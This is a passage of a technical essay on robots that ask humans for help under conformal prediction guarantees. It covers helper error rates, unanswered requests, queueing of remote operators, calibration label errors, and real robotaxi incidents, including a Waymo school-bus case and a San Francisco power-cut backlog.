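The η in the bound is the helper's error rate on the questions the robot asks, which may differ a lot from the helper's error rate on a representative sample of tasks. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, half of the test instructions were clear and half were ambiguous, and the system was meant to ask for clarification only about the ambiguous ones. If a helper were wrong about 2% of the clear instructions and 18% of the ambiguous ones, a test on all the instructions would give an average error rate of 10%. Multiplying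 this by a help rate of 50% would give an estimated loss of 5 points. But the robot would ask only about the ambiguous half, where η is 18%, so the true loss would be 9 points.

The helper's average error rate becomes more misleading as the robot asks for help less often. Suppose a helper would be wrong in 5% of all tasks, and the robot asks in 8% of them. If the errors were spread evenly, they would lower the success rate by 0.4 percentage points. If they all fell on tasks where the robot asks, η would be over 60% and the success rate would drop by 5 points. When only an average over all tasks is available, the safe approach for single-decision tasks is to subtract the whole average from the bound, without multiplying it by the help rate.

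Whether people err most where robots ask depends on the question. The person who gave the instruction knows which bowl they meant, even if their words were ambiguous to the robot. But a person asked what went wrong may lack the same evidence the robot lacks. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, image classifiers identified the cause of a failed grasp at most 55% of the time, while a classifier using the robot's force sensors was right 99% of the time. A bystander, like a camera, can't see grip force or friction, so a bystander asked why an object slipped may well have to guess, though Pathak and Krishna did not test whether people would do better than the classifiers.

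## How often do people pick the wrong option?

How often people pick the wrong option depends on what the robot asks. "Which drawer?" is about a preference, so the right answer is largely whatever the person who gave the instruction wants. They don't have to find anything out, though they can still mishear the question or tap the wrong button. Anyone, including that person, can be wrong about a factual question such as "Which bowl is microwave-safe?"

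Choosing from one list can involve both what a person wants and what is safe. If a robot asks whether to microwave a plastic bowl or a metal one, someone who wants the metal bowl heated can answer accurately and still wreck the microwave. Only the person with the wish can say with authority what it is, so a flatmate or remote operator asked which mug the cook wants has to guess.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of instructions for a kitchen robot, shows how these questions might be mixed in practice. It pairs each of its 1,000 ambiguous instructions with a clear version and sorts the ambiguous ones by the knowledge needed to resolve them.

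| Kind of ambiguity | Share of instructions | Example | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Which mug to pour the coffee into, when there is a ceramic one and a glass one | Always |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | Rarely |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to use for buffalo wings, when it has to be microwave-safe | Sparingly, but an obvious question is more acceptable here |

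The shares don't measure how often each category comes up in real kitchens, because ChatGPT wrote the ambiguous versions from three prompts, one for each category. The research team then sorted the results by hand. The dataset also includes a ready-made answer to every question, so it can't show how often people would answer wrongly.

A robot that followed the last column would mostly ask about preferences, where its helper is most reliable. But KnowNo's rule depends only on how many options pass the threshold, whatever the question is about. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and other methods on AmbiK with four language models, and all of the methods performed poorly. They concluded that the models' probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. A robot using such a method may therefore ask many factual questions, the kind on which researchers have measured people's mistakes.

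### What people do with a machine's short list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants, whom they recruited online. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- name the everyday object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle, after seeing it for 0.22 seconds (20 possible answers)
- choose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment (10 possible answers)
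- say what a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team (20 possible answers)

For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. People who saw a list also saw the probability that it contained the correct answer, which was about the same for both kinds of list. They could choose an answer that wasn't on the list. The conditions favoured good performance, since everyone had 20 practice questions, saw the correct answer after each response and earned a bonus for accuracy.

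In all three tasks, people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given three-item lists or no list. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-item lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* shows the accuracy without a list only in a chart, but its effect sizes imply roughly 48%, if scores varied about as much in that group as in the others.

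However, the robot's guarantee assumes a helper who never picks the wrong option, so improving people's accuracy isn't enough. The table compares people's accuracy with the share of conformal lists that contained the correct answer.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Lists containing the correct answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy of the model's first guess | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
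| Accuracy of people with the list | at most about 89% | 59.1% | below 91.1% |
| Wrong although the list had the correct answer | at least 5% of questions | at least 33% | at least 7% |

The last row is the second row minus the fourth. Its values are minimums because some correct answers may have come from outside the list. For names, Cresswell and colleagues report only that people did worse than the model's first guess, which is enough to set a minimum.

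On the emotion task, people therefore chose a wrong answer at least 36% of the time when the list included the correct one. Some of these answers are hard to call mistakes. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the options were admiration, approval and optimism. The dataset's answer is optimism, but approval seems just as reasonable. The other two tasks have more clear-cut answers, and their minimum error rates, again counting only lists with the correct answer, are about 5% and 7%.

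The people who labelled emotions and names would have scored higher if they had always accepted the model's first guess. A robot would therefore do worse by asking them about every case than by never asking.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of helper. An "expert verifier" always picks the correct label when it is on the list, and a "random guesser" picks from the list at random. KnowNo's proof assumes an expert verifier. With the three-item lists of emotions, an expert verifier would have scored 94.4% and a random guesser 31.5%. The real participants scored 55.4%, which is closer to the random guesser's score.

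### Long lists and hard questions

Cresswell and colleagues found that people were most accurate, and gained most from the model, when the conformal list had one item. A robot with only one option on its list acts without asking, so its helper never sees such a list.

The remaining questions are harder for people as well as for the model. Participants who saw no lists also did worse on the examples for which the model produced long lists. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but the pattern appeared in all three tasks. For factual questions, η is therefore probably higher than the helper's average error rate.

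It also makes the effect of list length hard to isolate. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less refined procedure that raised the average list length from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The drop came from having fewer one-item lists, since people did about as well as before on lists of any given length. A robot that made the equivalent change would mainly ask more questions, and each answer would be about as reliable as before.

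*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a larger range of list lengths. Six hundred people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no suggestions, the model's top guess with its score, the top ten guesses with their scores, or a conformal list ordered by the model's confidence but without scores. They could also search the full set of labels.

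On difficult photographs, people with conformal lists were right 74.2% of the time when the lists were relatively short and 52.8% when they were long. The lists averaged 8 and about 51 labels according to the paper's table, although its text gives smaller numbers that match the easy photographs. In both groups, 90% of the lists contained the correct label. When the correct label was on the list, people therefore failed to choose it at least 18% of the time with the shorter lists and at least 41% with the longer ones. The photographs with long lists were probably harder to recognise, so length may not explain the whole difference.

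The results for 51 labels have little relevance to KnowNo, because its lists have at most five entries. They are more relevant to S-ATLAS, which could in principle list most of the 28 actions on its menu.

The most direct measurement of the helper's error rate comes from photographs that Zhang and colleagues degraded with blur, frost or snow but that were still easy for the model. Every display for these photographs included the correct label, so every mistake was a failure to choose it.

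| What people saw | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model's top guess, with its score | 10.4% |
| The top ten guesses, with their scores | 14.3% |
| A conformal list, without scores | 20.5% |

Even when the screen showed only one suggestion and it was correct, one answer in ten was wrong. Zhang and colleagues think the scores may have helped people who saw the ten-item lists find the right label. The experiment can't confirm this, because the displays differed in both length and whether they showed scores.

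Scores and rankings encourage people to take the first item. If a helper always does so, the robot does what it would have done without asking. In the photograph experiment, 26 people with conformal lists said that they trusted the suggestions, and half of them said that they concentrated on the top ones. Neither trial tested the effect of changing the order of the options. That effect would be worth measuring, because KnowNo shows options in order of score.

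If a kitchen robot's misses cluster on instructions involving the microwave, a designer could calibrate those instructions separately so that they reach 85% coverage on their own. The link between length and accuracy also complicates this fix. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports further randomised trials of this kind of calibration. People's accuracy improved more on some groups of examples than on others, and equalising coverage between the groups made the differences larger.

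Their explanation is that people's accuracy depends more on the length of a list than on its coverage. Raising coverage for a hard group means lengthening its lists, which makes them less useful. A robot calibrated separately for the microwave would leave the correct option off its list less often there, but it would ask more questions and might get worse answers.

The paper recommends giving every group lists of similar length instead. That advice suits people who can choose an answer outside the list, but it suits a robot less well. Shorter lists for microwave instructions would omit the correct option more often, and some would contain only one option, a wrong one, which the robot would act on without asking anyone.

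### Do people notice when the correct option is missing?

KnowNo's helper must also halt the robot when none of the options is correct. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people with conformal lists chose an answer from the list 95% of the time for objects, 92% for emotions and 99% for names. They had read on screen that the list had a 94%, 92% and 98% chance, respectively, of containing the correct answer. They therefore chose an answer outside the list about as often as those probabilities implied they should.

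On the emotion task, people rejected about 8% of lists, and about 8% of lists lacked the correct answer, but these could be largely different lists. Participants knew the probability that a list contained the correct answer and saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how often to distrust the lists without learning which ones to distrust. Someone answering a robot's question at home would usually have neither kind of information.

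Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case, a group of badly degraded photographs for which the model's top ten guesses included the correct label only 20% of the time. People who saw these guesses were right 30.1% of the time, even though they could search for any other label. People who saw no suggestions were right 52.2% of the time.

Some participants saw a list of ten labels with each of 12 degraded photographs. A quarter of them never chose a label outside the lists, although on average three or four of their 12 lists didn't contain the correct one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the model, but they leave the cause open.

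Conformal prediction makes lists without the correct option less common. On the same group of photographs, the conformal lists contained the correct label 90% of the time, and people who used them did about as well as people without suggestions. But some lists still lack the correct option, and these are the only ones on which a helper needs to halt the robot. If people treat them as they treated the ten-item lists, many will choose the closest wrong option instead.

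An experiment with a physical robot gives some reason for optimism. In Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, researcher Cindy Bethel describes interviews in which people who had witnessed a scene were asked questions that mentioned objects that had not been there. When a human asked the questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people given no false information, but the false details had no effect when a small humanoid robot called NAO asked the questions from the same script.

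This might not hold for household robots, because remembering a scene is different from choosing an action, and the people labelling photographs were clearly influenced by a machine's suggestions. If it does, a question that wrongly assumes one of two bowls is the right one might mislead people less when a robot asks it than when a person does. A designer still shouldn't count on people noticing that the right bowl is missing, but a "none of these" option would at least let them say so.

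### From labelling pictures to helping in a kitchen

In the labelling trials, participants answered questions of fact, and the correct label didn't depend on what they wanted. The trials are therefore weak evidence about how often someone would answer wrongly when asked whether they want the ceramic mug or the glass one. That person doesn't have to recognise anything in a blurred photograph, so their error rate should be much lower, although none of these trials measured it.

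The percentages don't transfer directly to factual questions in a kitchen either. A person who can pick up a plate and look for a microwave-safe mark has better evidence than someone who sees an object for 0.22 seconds. But participants in the Cresswell trial had practice, feedback and a financial reason to be careful, while someone cooking dinner may answer without looking up. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still don't clearly understand how conformal lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Part of the difficulty is that no single way of using such a list is best, so people have to find their own.

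AmbiK's categories show why the kind of question matters even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a robot asked about every ambiguous instruction in the dataset, and its helper was wrong about 2% of preferences, 2% of common-sense questions and 20% of safety questions. These rates are invented, though the last is close to the error rate with conformal lists on the easy degraded photographs. The average error rate would be 4.8%, which would look small in the success bound even though safety questions, where a wrong answer is most likely to start a fire, would account for about 65% of the wrong answers and only 15.5% of the questions.

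### A wrong answer from remote staff

Some driverless cars stop and ask a person for help, and in one documented case outside the laboratory, the person answered a safety question wrongly. These cars are not known to use conformal prediction or to carry a guarantee like KnowNo's.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, according to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus was picking up children in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended.

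A Waymo car sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't describe what the agent could see.

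The car had already stopped, correctly, so the agent's answer made a safe situation dangerous. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. "No" would have been correct if the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or if it was one with its signals off, so it is unclear from the reply which part the agent got wrong. Asking about the bus and the signals separately would have shown this, and might have made the agent look for the stop arms.

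This case shows that trained staff can give a wrong answer to a simple question, but not how often they do, since a rate would require the total number of questions as well as the number of wrong answers. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo did say that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but it doesn't show how many questions each agent answers.

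Counting Waymo's other school bus violations wouldn't show how many wrong answers its human helpers gave. US regulators opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of its cars in November, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry concerns whether a software update fixed the cars' behavior around school buses, so some cars may have passed a bus without asking anybody.

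## What happens when nobody answers in time?

The Waymo agent who misjudged the school bus did reply. A robot can also get no answer, because its helper is asleep, in a meeting or busy with another robot. The published guarantees don't cover this case, because they don't account for elapsed time. Ren and colleagues include a time horizon in their bound for longer tasks, but they measure it in decisions rather than minutes.

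S-ATLAS, Wang and colleagues' planner for robot teams, has the same gap. When a robot is uncertain, the team first tries choosing its actions in a different order. If that hasn't worked after a set number of tries, the algorithm asks a human operator for the action, but it has no step for when the operator is away. Each robot's choice goes into the prompt for the next robot, so one unanswered question stops the planning for the whole team.

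### What silence does to the bound

The non-response rate, ν, is the share of requests that get no answer before a deadline, counting only requests where the correct option is on the list. Its effect on the success bound depends on what the robot does when the deadline passes.

A robot with no deadline waits for a reply. The bound for single-decision tasks stays at 1 − ε − hη, provided that someone eventually replies and nothing has changed in the meantime. But the bound now covers only eventual success, so a bowl that reaches the microwave the next morning counts the same as one that gets there in a minute.

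If the robot gives up at the deadline, every unanswered request becomes a failed task:

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − h(η + ν)

The two rates can be added because both are shares of the same requests. For longer tasks, the bound uses m, the expected number of requests per task, instead of h. The food-sorting robot asked 1.74 questions per task, so a ν of 10% would lower its bound from 75% to 57.6%, even if every answer it received was right.

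The robot could also fall back on its top-scored option. Suppose this option is correct for a share a of the unanswered requests. In a single-decision task, the bound becomes

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − h(η + ν(1 − a))

Conformal prediction puts no lower limit on a, because coverage applies to the whole list, not its first entry. Without further evidence, a could be zero, and the success guarantee is no stronger than if the robot had given up. A designer can estimate a from labelled cases by checking how often the top-scored option was correct when the robot would have asked. This estimate is useful only if the requests that go unanswered resemble those that get answered. If people are slowest to answer the hardest questions, a will be lower than the estimate.

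The food-sorting robot succeeds in 76% of tasks with a perfect helper and 41% without one. If the helper were away for one task in ten, chosen at random, a robot that fell back on its top-scored option would succeed in 72.5% of tasks. A robot that gave up when nobody answered would succeed in 68% to 69%, because it asks for help in almost every task. However, the first robot would leave food on the wrong plate in about 6 tasks in 100, most of which the second would have left unfinished.

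A robot that falls back on the top-scored option also loses the protection that halting provides, because it acts even when every option on the list is wrong.

### When standing still is dangerous

Whether a robot should wait, stop or guess depends on what could go wrong in each case.

| Situation | If the robot waits | If it takes the top-scored option | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bowls on the counter, microwave empty | Dinner is late | It may microwave the metal bowl | Waiting is safe |
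| Clean socks that could go in either of two drawers | The socks stay in the basket | Someone may have to move them | Guessing is safe if the robot reports what it did |
| A pan heating on the stove | The food may catch fire | It depends on the options | Turn off the heat, then wait |
| A truck facing an unusual road closure on a freeway | It may block a lane | It may drive into the closed area | Leave the freeway |

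Turning off the heat is a good fallback because it is safe whichever answer the person would have given. But it leaves the meal uncooked, so it counts as a failure under the success bound. The calibration set doesn't cover fallbacks, so a designer has to test separately whether the robot can carry them out.

The truck example comes from driverless truck developer Aurora's (2026) reply to Senator Markey's questions about remote staff. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe if its request goes unanswered for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that such plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice. A vehicle that asked for help because it couldn't find a way forward may also be unable to find a way off the road.

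A safe wait can become unsafe if it lasts long enough. In July 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Those cars were waiting because of gridlock rather than unanswered requests, but a robot waiting for a reply also uses power.

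### Looking for another helper

Research on office robots dealt with absent helpers more than a decade before KnowNo. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models a robot that gets lost in a building and asks people in their offices where it is. Each person has an availability, the probability of answering before the robot stops waiting, and an accuracy, the probability that an answer is right. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action it can without help.

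This accuracy covers only the requests that someone answers, so it needs converting before it can go into the bound. If a person answers 70% of requests and gets 90% of those answers right, ν is 30% and η is 7% (10% of 70%). Together, missing and wrong answers account for 37% of requests. Using the unconverted 10% error rate as η would give 40%.

The robot can learn these rates as it operates. In a simulation with two people whose true availabilities were 70% and 40%, it estimated 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. But a lost robot can't be certain whose office it is in, so it may attribute the silence to the wrong person. The model also has no penalty for an unanswered question, on the assumption that it bothered nobody, but this leaves out the time the robot spent waiting.

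In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) observed that earlier work largely assumed that help was always available or that the robot could wait indefinitely. Their robot, CoBot, carries things between floors but has no arms to press elevator buttons. It waits by the elevator for help for a limited time, then goes to an office to find someone. It chooses the office by weighing the distance against the chances that the person is in, is willing to help and knows how. If that person doesn't help, it tries another office, and it reports failure when none are left.

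Asking a second person lowers ν. If one person is available 70% of the time and the other 40%, and their absences are unrelated, both fail to answer only 18% of the time. But their absences may be related, for example when both are at the same meeting, and each attempt uses up part of the deadline.

Anyone can press an elevator button, but for questions about someone else's preferences, a substitute helper mostly turns missing answers into wrong ones.

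### One helper and twenty robots

A helper who is present may still be too busy. Suppose one person serves 20 robots and needs 30 seconds per answer on average, so they can handle 120 requests per hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that answer times also vary at random (many short, a few long), and that the helper takes requests in order of arrival. If λ requests arrive per hour and the helper can answer μ, then

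mean wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

share of requests that wait longer than t = (λ/μ) e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The table counts a request as unanswered if the helper hasn't started on it within a minute. The bounds use an ε of 15%, an h of 67%, as in KnowNo's kitchen experiment, and a helper who never answers wrongly.

| Requests per robot per hour | Mean wait | Wait over a minute (ν) | Success bound | Success bound if robots withdraw requests after a minute |
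|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 seconds | 9% | 79% | 81% |
| 5 | 150 seconds | 60% | 45% | 72% |
| 6 | grows without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 18% | 68% |

Going from 2 to 5 requests multiplies the work by 2.5 and the mean wait by 10. At 5 requests the helper is busy 83% of the time, which leaves little time to clear a backlog after a busy spell.

The last column shows how much of the loss comes from answering requests that have already expired. If each robot cancels its request after a minute and doesn't ask again, the helper spends time only on requests that haven't expired. At 5 requests per hour, this cuts the share of requests that go unanswered from 60% to 20%.

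The deadline affects ν as much as the helper does. If the robots can wait five minutes, ν is close to zero at 2 requests per hour and about 16% at 5. If a one-minute deadline has to cover both the wait and the answer itself, ν rises to 26% at 2 requests per hour and 72% at 5.

The model uses a constant request rate, however many robots are stuck. This assumption is pessimistic because a robot that stops while it waits sends no new requests. When the calculation accounts for this, the mean wait is about 58 seconds instead of 150 if each robot sends 5 requests per hour of working time. At 6 requests per hour, the queue settles at a mean wait of about 83 seconds, with three of the 20 robots idle at any moment.

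Sharing helpers makes a larger difference. Ten helpers who take requests from a common queue for 200 robots each have the same workload as one helper with 20 robots. But at 5 requests per robot per hour, sharing cuts the mean wait from 150 seconds to about 9, and fewer than 2% of requests wait over a minute. Waits are shorter because the other nine helpers can keep taking requests while one is busy with a long answer.

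### When every robot asks at once

All these figures depend on requests arriving independently. Suppose instead that once an hour, a power cut or a new type of packaging confuses all 20 robots at the same moment. Each robot then sends only one request per hour, half the lightest load in the table. But the helper can start on only about three requests within the first minute, so 85% miss the deadline, and the last robot waits nine and a half minutes on average. Ten helpers sharing 200 robots do no better, because they can start on only about 30 requests in the first minute, so 85% still miss the deadline.

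A shared cause, such as a power cut, also raises h and ν together, because the robots ask more often when answers are slowest. A designer who multiplies the usual help rate by the share of the day when the helper is busy will therefore underestimate the loss. The correct ν is an average over requests, including those made in the worst hour. Coverage may suffer too, since the calibration set probably contains few scenes from a power cut.

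This happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars wait until staff deal with the request, which usually happens promptly.

For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), describes a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to congestion. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

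Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. That success rate looks excellent if there is no deadline, but with a two-minute deadline all 1,593 stops are failures. Neither figure gives ν, because Waymo has not published the number of requests, and some cars stopped for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic.

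In the city's account, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency doesn't establish that either car was waiting for an answer, and it acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers then called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A backup that depends on people at the same company can fail for the same reason as the original request.

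Answering requests in order of arrival may also be the wrong policy in such a jam. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car's request as independent.

### How many cars per person?

The queue example suggests that the number of cars each human agent serves matters. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) confirms the earlier estimate of about 43 cars per agent as of February. That ratio may be out of date, because by June the company was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

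The ratio is also a poor guide to waiting times. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent could easily handle 43 cars that each made one request per hour, but could not keep up if each made three. Not every car is on the road at once, and each agent may answer only the types of request they have trained for.

Waymo told Senator Markey that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that its cars resolve most of their questions themselves before anyone responds. In those cases, a missing answer does little harm. KnowNo's robot can't resolve its own questions this way, because it scores its options once and then waits. It could score them again as the scene changes, but the calibration covers only one round of scoring.

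According to the same letter, a car that loses contact with the staff drives on until it finds a place to pull over. On December 20 the staff were reachable but overloaded, and some cars stayed where they were. A check on the connection covers only the first case, but a deadline for the answer would cover both.

Waymo has since made changes that reduce the number of requests. Staff can mark an area as having a power cut, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals. An alert now warns the company when these requests suddenly increase. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. With fewer requests, safety depends more on the cars making the right decision without confirmation.

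Zoox, another robotaxi company, adjusts the number of cars instead. It told the senator in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or moves requests to another center. This works well if demand builds up gradually, but in a sudden blackout the cars already on the road would still all request help at once.

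## What if the helper and the calibration labels disagree?

A careful helper who answers at once can still fail a task, because coverage concerns the option that the calibration labels mark as correct. Here, the helper gives the answer they intend, not one chosen by mistake, but it differs from the label.

### Someone else's labels

Ren and colleagues labelled KnowNo's calibration cases themselves. This causes no trouble in an experiment where the same team decides what the simulated person wants, but in a home, an end user answers the robot's questions, and the labels reflect someone else's idea of a correct action.

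Honest answers can't fix this mismatch, because the robot may never ask the user a question. Suppose the top drawer is both the model's prediction and the labeled answer for where clean socks go, but the user keeps them in the bottom drawer. The list contains only the top drawer, so the robot puts the socks there without asking, and the task counts as a success under the labels.

Labels from real users help, but average coverage can meet the target even when coverage is poor for some users. Suppose 80% of tasks come from people whose wishes the model predicts well, and their coverage is 95%. The other 20% come from people with less common habits, whose coverage is 45%. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, which meets an 85% target, but in 55% of the second group's tasks, the option the person wants is missing from the list.

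One remedy is to calibrate separately for each user. Wang and colleagues give a formula under which an 85% target needs at least six labelled cases. With fewer, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so every option would pass. But six cases give 85% only on average over calibration sets. Ren and colleagues' stricter guarantee needs more cases, because it requires the set actually drawn to reach the target with 99% probability. The table applies their formula to an 85% target and estimates labelling times from their pace of 400 single-step cases in an hour and a half.

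| Cases the user labels | Average coverage the robot must aim for | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 97% | about 7 minutes |
| 100 | 93% | about 23 minutes |
| 400 | 89% | about 90 minutes |

With fewer than 29 cases, no threshold based on the scores is strict enough. With exactly 29, the threshold is the worst score in the user's set. A user can therefore save an hour of labelling, but the robot's lists will be longer and it will ask more questions from then on. Cases for multi-step tasks take longer to label.

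Users with similar habits could pool their labels, so that twenty households would need only 20 cases each to reach 400. But the guarantee would then be an average over the twenty, and an unusual household would still have the same problem.

A designer could instead raise the target for everyone. If at most 3% of all tasks lack the correct option, a group that accounts for 20% of tasks can lack it in at most 15% of its own. A common target of 97% thus guarantees that group 85% without anyone identifying its members. This works only if the calibration set includes the group's own labels in proportion to its share of tasks. It also becomes impractical for small groups. Guaranteeing 85% to one household in a hundred would require a common target of 99.85%, which needs at least 666 calibration cases and would probably make the robot ask about almost everything.

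### Random errors lead to more questions

Labellers also make slips, such as clicking on the wrong option. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) found in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that random errors usually strengthen the guarantee. They calibrated an image classifier using one person's label for each photograph. About 5% of these labels differed from the majority choice of some 50 people. With a 90% target, the lists contained the majority's choice about 93% of the time and were longer than lists calibrated on the majority's labels.

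The 19 scores from the hand calibration show why. The threshold was the seventeenth score, 0.70, so an option passed if the model gave it at least 0.30. Suppose the labeller marks the wrong option as correct in the case with a nonconformity score of 0.05. The model gave the correct option 0.95 there, so the wrong one got at most 0.05, and the score rises to at least 0.95. The seventeenth score is now 0.83, and an option needs only 0.17 to pass. If the model gives one bowl 0.75 and the other 0.20, the robot would have acted alone before the labelling error, but now it asks for help.

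Longer lists make an image classifier more cautious than necessary, and they also make a robot depend more on its helper. Suppose random label errors add 3 points of coverage, as they did for the photographs, and raise h, the probability that the robot asks with the correct option on its list, by 20 points. If the helper answers 5% of those requests wrongly, the robot gains 3 points from the added coverage and loses 1 to the helper's mistakes. If the helper answers 20% wrongly, the robot loses 4. The label errors do net harm here once the helper's error rate, η, exceeds 15%. A designer also can't count on the extra coverage, since its size depends on label errors that nobody has identified.

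The extra coverage is also not guaranteed. Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage holds when errors are equally likely to land on any option. For scores like KnowNo's, the proof also requires a model that outputs the true probabilities of the noisy labels. In their simulation with ten classes and 5% of the labels wrong, uniform errors raised coverage from 90% to about 94%, and errors between easily confused classes had a similar effect. But coverage fell below the target when the errors replaced the rarest classes with the most common one.

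A labeller who marks the usual drawer out of habit, when the instruction called for a different one, makes the last kind of error. In the simulation, KnowNo's score was also more fragile than the other score, which adds up the probabilities of all the options that the model ranks at least as high as the labelled one.

Several methods try to remove the unnecessary caution, which would spare the helper some questions. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) calls this caution "often excessive" and adapts the lists to the label errors. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) estimates what each score would have been with a correct label. To use it, the designer must know the error rate or estimate it from the data. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) eliminates the coverage gap in systems that recalibrate during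 use, but only if the errors are uniform and occur at a known rate.

These conditions matter for a robot near a stove because a correction for uniform errors shortens the robot's lists. If the real errors are the kind that lowers coverage, the lists are already too short, and the correction makes them even shorter.

### Labels that lean towards the model

Calibration labels for robots are particularly prone to one such error, in which the labeller approves a wrong plan because it looks plausible. In KnowNo, the labeller chooses among plans that the model has written. People looking at degraded photographs often picked one of a model's suggestions even when all of them were wrong, and a KnowNo labeller could easily do the same.

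In the earlier example with 19 scores, a labeller might wrongly approve the model's favourite option in the two worst cases, where the correct options scored only 0.17 and 0.05. If the model gave those favourites 0.80 and 0.90, the recorded nonconformity scores would drop from 0.83 and 0.95 to 0.20 and 0.10. The seventeenth score on the new list would then be 0.52, which is only the fifteenth among the true scores. If labellers always made this error in the two worst cases, coverage would be 75% (15/20) instead of 85%.

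An option would now need a score of at least 0.48 to pass. In the microwave example, the plastic bowl had exactly 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.37, so the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking, which would be the correct choice here. But in another kitchen, the model might score the metal bowl higher by the same margin, and the robot would microwave that one without asking.

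Random labelling errors make the robot ask for help too often, which is easy to notice, but errors that favour the model make it look confident and efficient. Testing the robot on more cases from the same labellers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels would have the same bias and the measured coverage would be about 85%. A better check is to have people write down what they want before they see any options, and then match their answers to the model's plans.

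### When several answers are right

A label can also be correct but too narrow. If someone wants three blocks picked up in any order, there are six correct plans, and a calibration sequence can follow only one of them.

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues treat the correct plans as a tree, with a branch for every acceptable choice. At each step, they keep the acceptable option that the model scores highest and cut off the others. This leaves a single path, and they calibrate on it as if it were the only correct one. The proof then works as before, except that when the robot asks for help, the helper has to choose the branch that the calibration kept. This is why KnowNo's helper must pick the highest-ranked acceptable option.

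The block example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose an option passes if the model gives it at least 0.25, and at the start the model gives blue 0.40, yellow 0.30 and green 0.25 (invented scores). All three pass, so the robot asks which block to take first.

| | The helper picks blue, ranked first | The helper picks green, ranked third |
|---|---|---|
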